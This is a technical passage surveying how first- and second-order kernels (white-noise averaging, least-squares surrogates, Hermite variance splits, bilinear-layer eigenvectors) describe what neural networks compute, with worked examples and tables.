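But cross-correlation usually requires several tens of thousands of input–output pairs, according to Franz and Schölkopf. Even for an exactly linear network, when one correlates the output with a single input, the contributions of all the other inputs act as noise and cancel only gradually. With d inputs and N samples, the typical error of the whole kernel, relative to its size, is √((d + 1)/N). For 784 pixels, that is 28% after 10,000 samples and 2.8% after a million. Regression recovers a linear network exactly from 785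 of the same samples. Franz and Schölkopf cite a 1988 comparison by Korenberg and colleagues in which regression gave Wiener models that were orders of magnitude more accurate.

They also point out that the average error over white noise can be small even when errors are large on inputs that white noise rarely produces. This matters for image classifiers because random pixels almost never form anything like a photograph or a handwritten digit. Their objection that measurement noise contaminates the kernels does not apply to an ordinary trained network, which always returns the same output for the same input.

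### Averaging noise images by predicted class

Neuroscientists often use a simple form of this method. They show an animal random patterns, record a nerve cell, and average the patterns that came just before the cell fired. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) did the equivalent with image classifiers. They fed a million 28-by-28-pixel white-noise images to a convolutional network trained on MNIST, sorted the images by predicted digit, and averaged each group. This produced one template per digit, most of them recognisable.

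The templates are rescaled first-order kernels. Let y be 1 when the network predicts a given digit and 0 otherwise, and let q be the share of noise images x that receive that prediction. The template is the average of those images, which equals E[xy]/q. For white noise with mean zero and variance σ², E[xy] = σ²β, where β is the least-squares kernel, so the template is β multiplied by σ²/q. This kernel describes the yes-or-no decision rather than the score that the network computes for the digit, but estimating it requires only the predicted labels from the network.

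How well the method works depends on how often the network predicts each class. The MNIST network classified most of the noise as 8, which left fewer images for the other templates. A fully connected network and a recurrent one never predicted 1, so neither had a template for it. Borji and Lin also ran a million images of patterned noise through seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 categories. Depending on the classifier, 539 to 999 of the categories received no images.

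Borji and Lin generated noise with faint structure to reduce the number of samples needed. For MNIST, they described the training digits as combinations of 960 small striped patches, found the 250 main patterns of variation in those descriptions, and combined the patterns at random. The resulting templates looked more like digits than before. About 100 images from a briefly trained generative network were enough to produce recognisable templates.

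Some of this improvement may come from the noise, which was derived from digits. When input values are correlated, the group's average is proportional to Cov[x]β, which mixes the network's kernel with the structure of the noise. Multiplying the average by Cov[x]⁻¹ removes the effect of that structure. Borji and Lin give the formula for this "whitened" average and note that it is equivalent to least-squares regression.

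The shape of the noise distribution matters too. Suppose a unit's output depends only on the weighted sum w·x. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, explain that averaging recovers the direction of w if the distribution is spherically symmetric, meaning that all inputs of the same length are equally likely. The inputs that give any one value of w·x are then spread evenly around the direction of w, so their average lies along it. Gaussian white noise has this symmetry, but noise whose pixels are uniform between −1 and 1 does not. Without this symmetry, the average is usually biased, and collecting more samples does not remove the bias.

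### Li and colleagues' trained surrogate

Li and colleagues find the kernels by training a second network, which they call a "hacking network" because one of its uses is to attack a classifier whose weights are hidden. The first-order version is a single convolutional layer without an activation function, w * x + b. They feed random signals to the target network, record its outputs, and train w and b to minimise the mean squared error against them. After training, b is the constant term and w is the first-order kernel.

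The fit solves a least-squares problem iteratively. The error is a quadratic function of w and b, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. There are few weights to find because the same filter applies at every position. For example, two filters of nine values each combine into a first-order kernel with 17 values.

Li and colleagues checked the procedure on two small sigmoid networks with random filters, whose kernels they could also compute with the Taylor formulas.

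| Target network | Constant, computed | Constant, trained | Error of trained first-order kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutions, one sigmoid layer | −0.410236 | −0.410295 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three convolutions, two sigmoid layers | −0.018309 | −0.018295 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |

The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two kernels. For the two-convolution network, the kernel's size, measured the same way, is about 0.24, so the error is roughly 0.13% of the kernel's size. Li and colleagues got similar results with other random filters.

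### Belrose and Rigg's formula for Gaussian inputs

For a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, Belrose and Rigg derive the least-squares kernels directly from the weights, without sampling. They choose a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest further assumptions about the data. They want the kernels to describe the network more than the particular images used to train it.

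The derivation rests on Stein's lemma. For one Gaussian variable with mean μ and variance σ², the probability density p satisfies p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/σ². Integration by parts then gives, for a function g,

E[(x − μ)g(x)] = −σ² ∫ g(x)p′(x) dx = σ² ∫ g′(x)p(x) dx = σ² E[g′(x)]

With several inputs the result is Cov[x, f(x)] = Cov[x] E[∇f(x)], where ∇f(x), the gradient, lists the slopes of f with respect to each input. (Belrose and Rigg print a version that omits the product of the means, so it is exact only for inputs with mean zero.) Substituting this into the least-squares formula cancels the covariance matrix:

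β = E[∇f(x)]

For Gaussian inputs, the least-squares kernel is the network's average gradient. An input that has no effect on the network therefore gets a weight of exactly zero, even if it correlates strongly with other inputs.

Now take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, f(x) = v₀ + Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so its average slope is the probability that the unit is active. The sum entering unit j is Gaussian, with mean mⱼ = wⱼ·μ + bⱼ, where μ is now the vector of input means, and variance sⱼ² = wⱼᵀCov[x]wⱼ. Hence

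β = Σ vⱼ Φ(mⱼ/sⱼ) wⱼ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Each unit contributes its own linear filter, weighted by how often it is active. The constant is α = E[f(x)] − β·μ, and it follows from the average output of a ReLU, which is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where φ is the standard Gaussian density.

For a single ReLU unit whose inputs have mean zero, the table compares the average slope with the Taylor slope at zero.

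| Bias | Taylor slope | Average slope, s = 0.1 | Average slope, s = 1 | Average slope, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.540 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.159 | 0.460 |

A unit with a bias of −1 is inactive at the expansion point, so it is absent from the Taylor kernel, but it contributes to the least-squares kernel once the inputs vary enough to activate it.

Belrose and Rigg also give exact formulas for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and for gated units, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through an activation function. For other activation functions the integrals involve only one variable and are easy to compute numerically.

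The average-gradient rule also holds for deeper networks, but the simple formula does not, because the sums entering a second hidden layer are no longer Gaussian. In a related problem, *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU network's output under Gaussian inputs, but extending them to more hidden layers would require the full joint distribution of the sums entering the second activation function. Treating those sums as Gaussian gives only an approximation. For a deep network, one can instead average the gradient over random inputs, which introduces sampling error. In the paper's sampling comparison, a thousand times as many samples reduced the error in the mean by a factor of about 32, consistent with the usual square-root rule. Where the exact variance is available, the linear surrogate's R² can be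 computed without sampling, as βᵀCov[x]β divided by the variance of f(x).

### Quadratics and mixtures

For a quadratic surrogate, Belrose and Rigg add the products xᵢxⱼ to the list of inputs and solve the same regression. This requires averages of the form E[g(X)Y₁Y₂], where X is the sum entering a hidden unit, g is the activation function, and Y₁ and Y₂ are two of the inputs. Because all three variables are jointly Gaussian, each input splits into a part that depends linearly on X and a remainder that is independent of X and has mean zero:

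Y₁ = a₁ + c₁X + e₁ and Y₂ = a₂ + c₂X + e₂

Multiplying these out gives nine terms. The four that contain only one remainder average to zero, which leaves

E[g(X)Y₁Y₂] = c₁c₂E[g(X)X²] + (a₁c₂ + a₂c₁)E[g(X)X] + (a₁a₂ + Cov(e₁, e₂))E[g(X)]

The last bracket in the paper's equation 16 is missing a plus sign and should be a₁a₂ + Cov(e₁, e₂), not a₁a₂Cov(e₁, e₂). For example, let g be 1 everywhere, and let Y₁ and Y₂ both equal one standard Gaussian variable that is independent of X. The left side and the formula above then both equal 1, but the printed formula gives 0. The paper's general formula yields the correct sum, so the error does not affect the method.

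For a single Gaussian distribution there is a shorter route. Applying Stein's lemma twice shows that the second-order kernel is half the average of the network's second derivatives. For ReLU, whose slope jumps by 1 at the corner, that average is the probability density of the unit's sum at zero. With u a standard Gaussian variable, the best quadratic is

ReLU(u) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5u + 0.199u²

The second-order coefficient is finite, unlike its Taylor counterpart. If u has standard deviation s, the coefficient is 0.199/s.

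Because a single Gaussian is a crude model of data that fall into classes, Belrose and Rigg extend the derivation to mixtures in which each class has its own Gaussian. The overall covariance is the average covariance within the classes plus the covariance of the class means, and the same rule gives Cov[x, f(x)]. Fitting first-order kernels this way takes little computation. Fitting a quadratic on MNIST involves a matrix with about 95 billion entries, too many for a single GPU's memory, so they started from the solution for standard Gaussian inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted the coefficients by training on samples from the mixture.

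When the inputs come from a mixture distribution, the least-squares kernel is no longer the average gradient. Suppose a network computes tanh(5x), and its input x falls in two clusters centered at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The function is almost flat within both clusters, so its average gradient is only about 0.0015. The least-squares slope is about 0.99, because the line has to rise from an output near −1 in one cluster to an output near 1 in the other. The fitted slope mainly describes the difference between classes, while the gradient describes the effect of small changes within a class.

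### Why Taylor and least-squares kernels differ

The function f(x) = x³ shows the difference most simply. Its slope at zero is 0, so its first-order Taylor kernel there is 0. For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance σ², the least-squares slope is

E[x · x³] ÷ E[x²] = 3σ⁴ ÷ σ² = 3σ²

The average gradient of x³ is E[3x²] = 3σ², which matches the fitted slope. The slope is 0.03 when σ = 0.1 and 12 when σ = 2. The variance alone does not determine the fitted slope.

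| Input distribution with variance σ² | Least-squares slope | R² of the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3σ² | 0.60 |
| Uniform | 1.8σ² | 0.84 |
| −σ and σ, equally often | σ² | 1.00 |

The Taylor surrogate is zero everywhere and has an R² of 0 in all three cases. Both kernels are correct. The Taylor kernel gives the function's slope at a point, and the least-squares kernel gives the single slope that fits best over a range.

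Wiener's series splits x³ into a first-order term, 3σ²x, and a third-order term, x³ − 3σ²x. Stopping after the first-order term leaves a slope of 3σ². Including the third-order term cancels that slope and restores x³, whose first-order coefficient is 0. The two coefficients therefore differ because the first series is truncated. *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System* (Miller, Vildavski and Norcia, 2008) points out that if a system is a finite Volterra series and the fit includes all its terms, any sufficient set of input amplitudes gives the same kernels. Otherwise, the kernels depend on the fitting procedure and the amplitudes.

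One example is the steep S-shaped curve x¹⁵/(50¹⁵ + x¹⁵). The curve and its first fourteen derivatives are zero at x = 0, so any Taylor polynomial about that point up to order 14 is zero everywhere. A cubic fitted by least squares over a range of x follows the curve's general shape, and a ninth-degree polynomial follows it closely. Outside that range, both polynomials quickly move away from the curve.

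A first-order kernel is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the input distribution used to fit it or, for a Taylor kernel, the expansion point. Two people could correctly analyse the same network, one using white noise and the other using images of digits, and get different kernels.

Li and colleagues could not have seen this in their checks, because their random inputs were too small. They scaled the inputs to unit norm, as in their check of the formula, which kept the standard deviation of the sums entering the first-layer sigmoids to about 0.125. It would be even smaller if they scaled whole batches of signals together, as their notation implies. The table shows the least-squares slope of a sigmoid for Gaussian sums of different sizes. The Taylor slope at zero is 0.25 for all of them.

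| Standard deviation of the sum | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.115 |

At an input standard deviation of 0.125, the fitted and Taylor slopes differ by only 0.4%, so the close agreement between the trained and computed kernels is expected. This agreement confirms that the training procedure works, but not that the procedure would recover the Taylor kernel of a network with larger inputs, because at a standard deviation of 3 the fitted slope is less than half the Taylor slope.

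## What a first-order kernel cannot represent

Even the best-fitting first-order kernel leaves out part of what most networks compute. For Gaussian inputs, one can calculate the size of that part exactly, because the output variance is the sum of separate contributions from each order.

### The variance by order

The split uses Hermite polynomials, which play the part of Wiener's terms when there is a single Gaussian input. The first four are

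h₀ = 1, h₁ = x, h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (x³ − 3x)/√6

If x is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), any two of these are uncorrelated, and each one after h₀ has variance 1. Any function with finite variance is a sum c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, where c_k is the average of f(x)h_k(x). The variances of uncorrelated terms add up, so

variance of f = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …

The best straight line is c₀ + c₁x, and its R² is c₁² divided by the total variance. For example, x³ = 3h₁ + √6h₃ has variance 9 + 6 = 15, so the line's R² is 9/15 = 0.60, the same value that least squares gave for a Gaussian input.

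With several independent inputs, the terms are products such as h₁(x₁)h₂(x₃), and the order of a product is the sum of the subscripts on h, here 1 + 2 = 3. *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) describes this version and calls the sum of the squared coefficients of each order the function's "weight" at that level. Correlated Gaussian inputs are linear combinations of independent ones, and substituting linear combinations into a polynomial does not raise its order, so the split also holds for correlated inputs.

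For a ReLU unit with standard normal input, *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) lists the coefficients as c₀ = 1/√(2π), c₁ = 1/2 and c₂ = 1/√(4π), and gives zero for every odd order from 3 up. The mean of the squared output is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341. The linear term accounts for 0.25 of this, or 73%, and the quadratic term adds 0.080, bringing the total to 97%.

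### From single units to whole networks

These figures for one unit do not carry over to a network. Adding two ReLU units that face opposite ways gives

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

When the two units are added, their linear parts, 0.5x and −0.5x, cancel, and their curved parts reinforce each other. A linear fit explains 73% of the variance of each unit but none of the variance of their sum. A quadratic fit explains 88% of the sum's variance. Changing the sign of the second unit's output weight makes the output x, which is exactly linear, so the linear R² rises from 0 to 1 without any change to the hidden units.

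A network with more units can also have no linear part. For inputs with mean zero and a network Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) without biases, Belrose and Rigg's formula for the linear part reduces to half the sum of the vectors aᵢwᵢ. This sum is zero, for instance, for three units with equal output weights and weight vectors of equal length 120 degrees apart.

Many different sets of hidden units produce the same first-order kernel, so the kernel does not identify the units. The information that identifies them is in the higher-order kernels. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) studies a network that learns to imitate another one-hidden-layer network, after a preprocessing step that removes the constant and linear parts of the target. Under the paper's assumptions, training still recovers the direction of every unit in the target network.

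### Products

A simple function with no linear part is x₁x₂, when the inputs are independent and have mean zero. Raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative, and the two effects cancel on average.

Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, is the same function in another form. If the inputs are −1 or 1, and the output is 1 when they differ and −1 when they match, the output equals −x₁x₂. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) splits the variance of functions of ±1 inputs by order in the same way, and all the variance of exclusive-or is at order two. For n inputs, parity (whether the number of −1s is even or odd) is the product of all n, so all its variance is at order n. With three inputs, the first- and second-order kernels are both zero. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no weighted sum of conditions can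 compute parity unless at least one condition involves every input.

Animals' motion vision also depends on products of brightness values. When a pattern moves to the right, the brightness at one point matches the brightness slightly further right a moment later. If both values are measured relative to the average, their product is positive for light and dark objects alike, whereas a linear sum has opposite signs for the two. Chen, Mandel and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability*, showed flickering patterns to walking fruit flies, recorded how they turned, and extracted second- and third-order kernels. They then applied the kernels to simulated moving photographs. The second-order response had a correlation of 0.44 with the true velocity, and adding the third-order response raised this to 0.54.

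### Zero weights on inputs that matter

Many functions mix linear and product terms. One example is 4X₁ − 3X₂X₃, which Morala and colleagues used to test NN2Poly. With independent standard normal inputs, its variance is 16 + 9 = 25. The best linear surrogate, 4X₁, has an R² of 64% and gives X₂ and X₃ zero weight. Yet raising X₂ by one unit changes the output by −3X₃, which is typically about 3 in size, while raising X₁ by one unit changes it by 4.

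For Gaussian inputs, the least-squares kernel is the average gradient, so an input whose positive and negative slopes cancel gets a weight of zero, just as an unused input does. Whether the slopes cancel can depend on the input distribution. If the mean of X₃ is 1 instead of 0, the weight of X₂ becomes −3 and the R² rises to 74%, although the function is the same. Testing whether a network ignores an input requires varying that input at many different values of the others and checking that the output never changes.

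### Even responses

A function f is even if reversing the sign of every input leaves the output unchanged. For such a function, f(x)xᵢ has opposite values at x and −x. If x and −x are equally likely, the average of f(x)xᵢ is zero for every i, so the first-order kernel is zero.

The classic biological case comes from the visual cortex, whose cells David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel divided into simple and complex. According to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, simple cells have distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions and sum their inputs roughly linearly. Complex cells do neither, and they are much less sensitive to a stimulus's position.

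In the standard model of a complex cell, two striped filters cover the same area, with the stripes of one shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The model adds the squares of the two filters' outputs. For stripes of contrast A at position θ within the cycle, the outputs are A cos θ and A sin θ, so the sum is A² for every θ. In *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, Rajan and Bialek (2013) treat this sum as a single feature, although no single linear filter can compute it. The model responds equally to a pattern and to its negative, so, as Samengo and Gollisch point out, the average of the patterns that precede its spikes is zero. An experimenter who measured only the first-order kernel would therefore find no sign of a response.

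The same problem affects image classifiers. If pixel values are measured from mid-grey, a linear surrogate's scores for an image and its negative always average to the surrogate's constant term. The surrogate therefore cannot give a high score to both a black 3 on white and a white 3 on black unless the constant is also high. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* describes a similar case, in which a linear edge detector receives edges of both polarities equally often. The detector's average response is the same for every orientation, but the variance depends on orientation.

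### Switches

One input can also determine whether another has any effect. Let the output be x₁ when x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, again with independent standard normal inputs. The first-order kernel is (0.5, 0), with an R² of 50%. Its weight for x₁ is 0.5, but raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by 1 when x₂ is positive and by 0 otherwise. Its weight for x₂ is zero, even though x₂ determines whether x₁ has an effect. If a negative x₂ reverses the effect of x₁ instead of removing it, both weights are zero.

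Gated units build such switches into a network directly. Two ordinary ReLU units can form one as well:

ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂)

This equals x₁ when 10x₂ > |x₁| and 0 when 10x₂ < −|x₁|. It takes other values only in the narrow band between these regions.

### Thresholds and saturation

A unit that responds only above a threshold t computes ReLU(x − t). The table gives its R² for standard normal inputs.

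| Threshold | Inputs that activate the unit | Linear R² | Quadratic R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 97% |
| 1 | 16% | 37% | 80% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.9% | 6% |

For inputs with a different spread, the result depends on the threshold measured in standard deviations, as the general formula in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) implies. The 97% figure for a quadratic therefore applies only to units that are active about half the time.

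Adding a fixed number of higher orders does not solve this problem at high thresholds. Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* that the share held by any fixed number of low orders shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. They also note that a constant zero becomes a reasonable approximation by squared error, because the unit is rarely active. At a threshold of 3, its mean squared error is only 0.0002.

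Saturation is the opposite case, in which the output stops rising. The extreme example is a switch that outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The best line has a slope of 0.80 and an R² of 64%. At x = 3 the line gives 2.4, but the switch never outputs more than 1. A second-order term adds nothing because the function is odd. A third-order term raises the R² only to 74%. Chen and colleagues call polynomials an inefficient description of saturating responses and suggest alternatives such as a linear filter followed by a single curve.

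### Patterns that can appear anywhere

Suppose a network detects two adjacent bright pixels anywhere on a ring of four. It responds to 1100 and its shifted copies 0110, 0011 and 1001, but not to 1010 or 0101. If every shift of an image is equally likely, every pixel has the same relation to the output, so all four get the same weight. The first-order kernel then measures only total brightness, which is 2 in all six images.

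Minsky and Papert proved a general result of this kind, the group invariance theorem, which *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons* restates. If a weighted sum of features can compute a yes-or-no function that stays the same when the input is shifted, it can do so with equal weights on all features that are shifted copies of one another. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2022) proves that a linear rule can separate patterns along with all their shifted copies only if it can separate the patterns' averages over the shifts. In the ring example, both patterns average to (½, ½, ½, ½), so no linear rule can separate them along with their shifted copies.

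A convolutional network loses this information at the step that combines positions. Before that step, the output at each position has a first-order filter that can show which local pattern raises it. After that step, if the score is the same for every shift of the image, its first-order filter has equal weights on all pixels. A linear surrogate avoids most of this problem on MNIST because the digits are centred.

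### Linear and additive

An additive function is a sum of functions of the individual inputs. It has no interactions, but each function in the sum may be a curve. For example, a crop's yield may rise with rainfall up to a point and then fall, whatever the soil is like. A first-order kernel cannot represent this rise and fall because it has only one slope for rainfall, which may be close to zero.

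| Function of standard normal inputs | Linear R² | R² of the best additive function |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂² | 33% | 100% |
| \|x₁\| + \|x₂\| | 0% | 100% |
| 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ | 64% | 64% |
| x₁x₂ | 0% | 0% |

The second-order variance that a first-order kernel misses comes from both curved terms in single inputs, h₂(xᵢ), and products of different inputs, xᵢxⱼ, so a low linear R² is not evidence of interactions. If a ReLU unit weights d inputs equally and has no bias, the curved terms account for 1/d of its second-order variance and the products account for the rest. The curved terms' share is half with two inputs and about 0.1% with 784. Interactions therefore account for nearly all the second-order variance in units that draw on many pixels, but curved terms may matter just as much in a table with a few variables.

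### High R² and wrong decisions

A linear surrogate with a high R² can still classify inputs differently from the network, because R² averages over all inputs while a decision depends on which side of a boundary the score falls. For example, a network might predict class A when x₁ + 0.2x₂x₃ is positive. The linear surrogate x₁ has an R² of 96%, but it predicts a different class from the network for 5% of inputs. Among inputs where the surrogate's score is within 0.1 of zero, the two disagree on 31%. A small error in the score changes the decision only near the boundary, so the disagreements fall mostly on close cases, which are often the ones people want explained.

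Rare inputs contribute little to the average error, even when the errors on them are large. Suppose the output is x₁ when x₂ is at most 3 and x₁ − 5 when x₂ exceeds 3, which happens for about one input in 740. The best linear surrogate has an R² of 97% and gives x₂ a weight of −0.02. On the rare inputs its error is about 5, or five times the output's standard deviation. Drawing more samples from the same distribution would hardly change the R², so anyone looking for this behaviour would have to test large values of x₂ on purpose.

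### When the linear part dominates

If a network is exactly linear over the inputs of interest, its constant and first-order kernel give the output for each of those inputs and the effect of changing one or more input values at once. For an MNIST-sized image, these 785 numbers per output fully explain how the output depends on the input.

A high R² still limits the error when it is below 1. At an R² of 99%, the root-mean-square error is a tenth of the output's standard deviation, and by Chebyshev's inequality the error exceeds half a standard deviation for at most 4% of inputs. Morala and colleagues' constrained forest-type network came close to an R² of 1.

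A first-order kernel can be useful even if the response is strongly curved. If the output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, white-noise averaging recovers the direction of the weights, unless the average slope is zero, as it is for even responses. Plotting the output against the weighted sum then shows the curve, and the direction and curve together describe the response completely.

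A nonlinear network can also depend on the directions in a linear surrogate. Belrose and Rigg took MNIST images and removed the ten directions, out of 784, that a linear surrogate responds to. The ReLU network's accuracy fell to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

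## What second-order kernels add and what they cost

The best linear surrogate for 4X₁ − 3X₂X₃ gives X₂ and X₃ no weight, while a second-order kernel keeps their product. A second-order kernel can also represent exclusive-or, a complex cell, and a response to a shape in either polarity, all cases where the first-order kernel can be zero. But second-order kernels are large. For a digit classifier, the kernel is a table of 784 by 784 numbers for each digit.

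### Eigenvectors as input patterns

For a single output, the second-order kernel is a symmetric matrix Q whose entry in row i and column j is h₂(i, j), and the second-order term is xᵀQx.

An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q stretches without turning, so that Qv = λv. The number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If each has length 1, then

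xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

Each eigenvector v has one entry per input, so for an image classifier it can be displayed as an image. The product v·x measures how well an input image x matches this pattern. The product is squared, so matching the pattern's negative has the same effect. The eigenvalue determines whether a match raises or lowers the output, and by how much. There are no cross terms between the patterns, so one can interpret each separately.

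For −3x₂x₃, the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and −1.5 in the other two places. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1.5, −1.5), so (1, −1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (−1.5, −1.5), so (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue −1.5. Hence

−3x₂x₃ = 1.5·((x₂ − x₃)/√2)² − 1.5·((x₂ + x₃)/√2)²

At x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 1, the two terms are 0.75 and −6.75, which add up to −6. The output rises when the inputs differ and falls when they are alike. Every product of two different inputs splits this way into a positive and a negative pattern of equal strength.

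The standard model of a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two filters. If the filters are perpendicular and have equal length, they are eigenvectors of the second-order kernel with the same positive eigenvalue. Any other perpendicular pair of that length in the same plane gives the same kernel, so when eigenvalues are equal, the kernel determines the plane but not the individual filters.

For independent standard normal inputs, the matches v·x are also independent and standard normal, and the square of each has variance 2. The second-order variance is therefore 2(λ₁² + λ₂² + …). The term −3x₂x₃ contributes 2(2.25 + 2.25) = 9 of the total variance of 25. A shortened list of eigenvectors keeps the same fraction of the second-order variance as it does of the summed λ².

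### Networks that are exactly quadratic

For an ordinary network, a second-order kernel is only an approximation. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoided the approximation by using a bilinear layer. Each hidden unit in this layer multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, with no activation function. A unit with weight vectors w and v outputs (w·x)(v·x), so its kernel has the entries ½(wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ). If an output is a weighted sum of such units, its kernel is the same weighted sum of their kernels. This kernel describes the layer exactly and can be computed from the weights alone. If the layer has biases, adding a constant input of 1 puts the constant, linear and quadratic terms into one matrix.

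Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers with different weights compute the same function exactly when their symmetric kernels are equal.

On MNIST, Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer and computed a matrix for each digit. Only a small fraction of each matrix's eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly respond to strokes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the eigenvectors detect local edges, including the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit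 lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors of networks trained from different random starting points had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

Pearce and colleagues ran one test with a known answer, using a task from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to output "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative, which is an even response of the kind that first-order kernels miss. They could not analyse the challenge's own network because it was not bilinear, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target, and that eigenvector alone was enough to do the task.

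An exactly quadratic network can still behave almost linearly on its data. If the inputs have mean μ, then

xᵀQx = μᵀQμ + 2μᵀQ(x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀQ(x − μ)

and the middle term is linear in the distance from the mean. The average MNIST image is not black, so a network without biases has a first-order kernel of zero at the all-black image but usually a sizeable one around the average digit. Good accuracy on MNIST, where linear classifiers already do well, is therefore weak evidence that a network needs interactions.

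In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained bilinear networks of different depths on SVHN, a harder test made up of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. A linear model reached 23% accuracy, while a single quadratic layer reached 83.8%. One likely reason is that house numbers may be lighter or darker than their background.

| Layers | Highest order | Bilinear network | ReLU network |
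|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The bilinear networks trail the ReLU networks by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Depth adds only 2.7 points to the accuracy of the single quadratic layer.

Each added bilinear layer doubles the highest order, so a network with three of them can have terms up to eighth order in its pixels. But in their three-layer network, Dooms and colleagues found that linear terms, the entries that pair a feature with the constant input, made up about 90% of the norm (the overall size) of the first two layers' matrices. They could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear, and the resulting pictures looked like digits. If the first two layers were exactly linear, the whole network would be second-order. However, the 90% is a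 share of the weights' norm rather than of the output's variance, so we can't tell from it how much a second-order surrogate would miss.

Exact kernels also help with rare inputs, which barely affect an R² measured on ordinary data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the similarity of two bilinear networks from their weights, as an average over all Gaussian inputs. They trained an SVHN network to label any image with a small black diamond in one corner as a 9, which it did for 96% of the marked images. They then measured how sharply each similarity score separated versions of the network saved before the change from versions saved after it. Comparing outputs on unmarked images gave a separation of 0.09, while the weight-based measure gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on marked images gave 0.62, but that requires knowing about the diamond.

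### Quadratic layers in language models

In a language model, a layer's inputs and outputs are long lists of numbers, and the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. They then computed a second-order kernel for each output feature.

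Their main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One feature becomes active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its kernel has strong entries for pairs that combine a negation feature with a negative-sentiment feature, and almost none for either feature paired with itself. The kernel therefore represents a product of two inputs, and as in the −3x₂x₃ example, it has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A value computed from only the two corresponding eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activity. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand.

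A broader test used three models with 6, 12 and 16 layers. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activity, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature is active. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to an R² of 0.56 even after the best rescaling, so two eigenvectors capture the main trend of a typical feature but leave much of its variation unexplained. The result also depends on the autoencoder. Training one on the 16-layer model for 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

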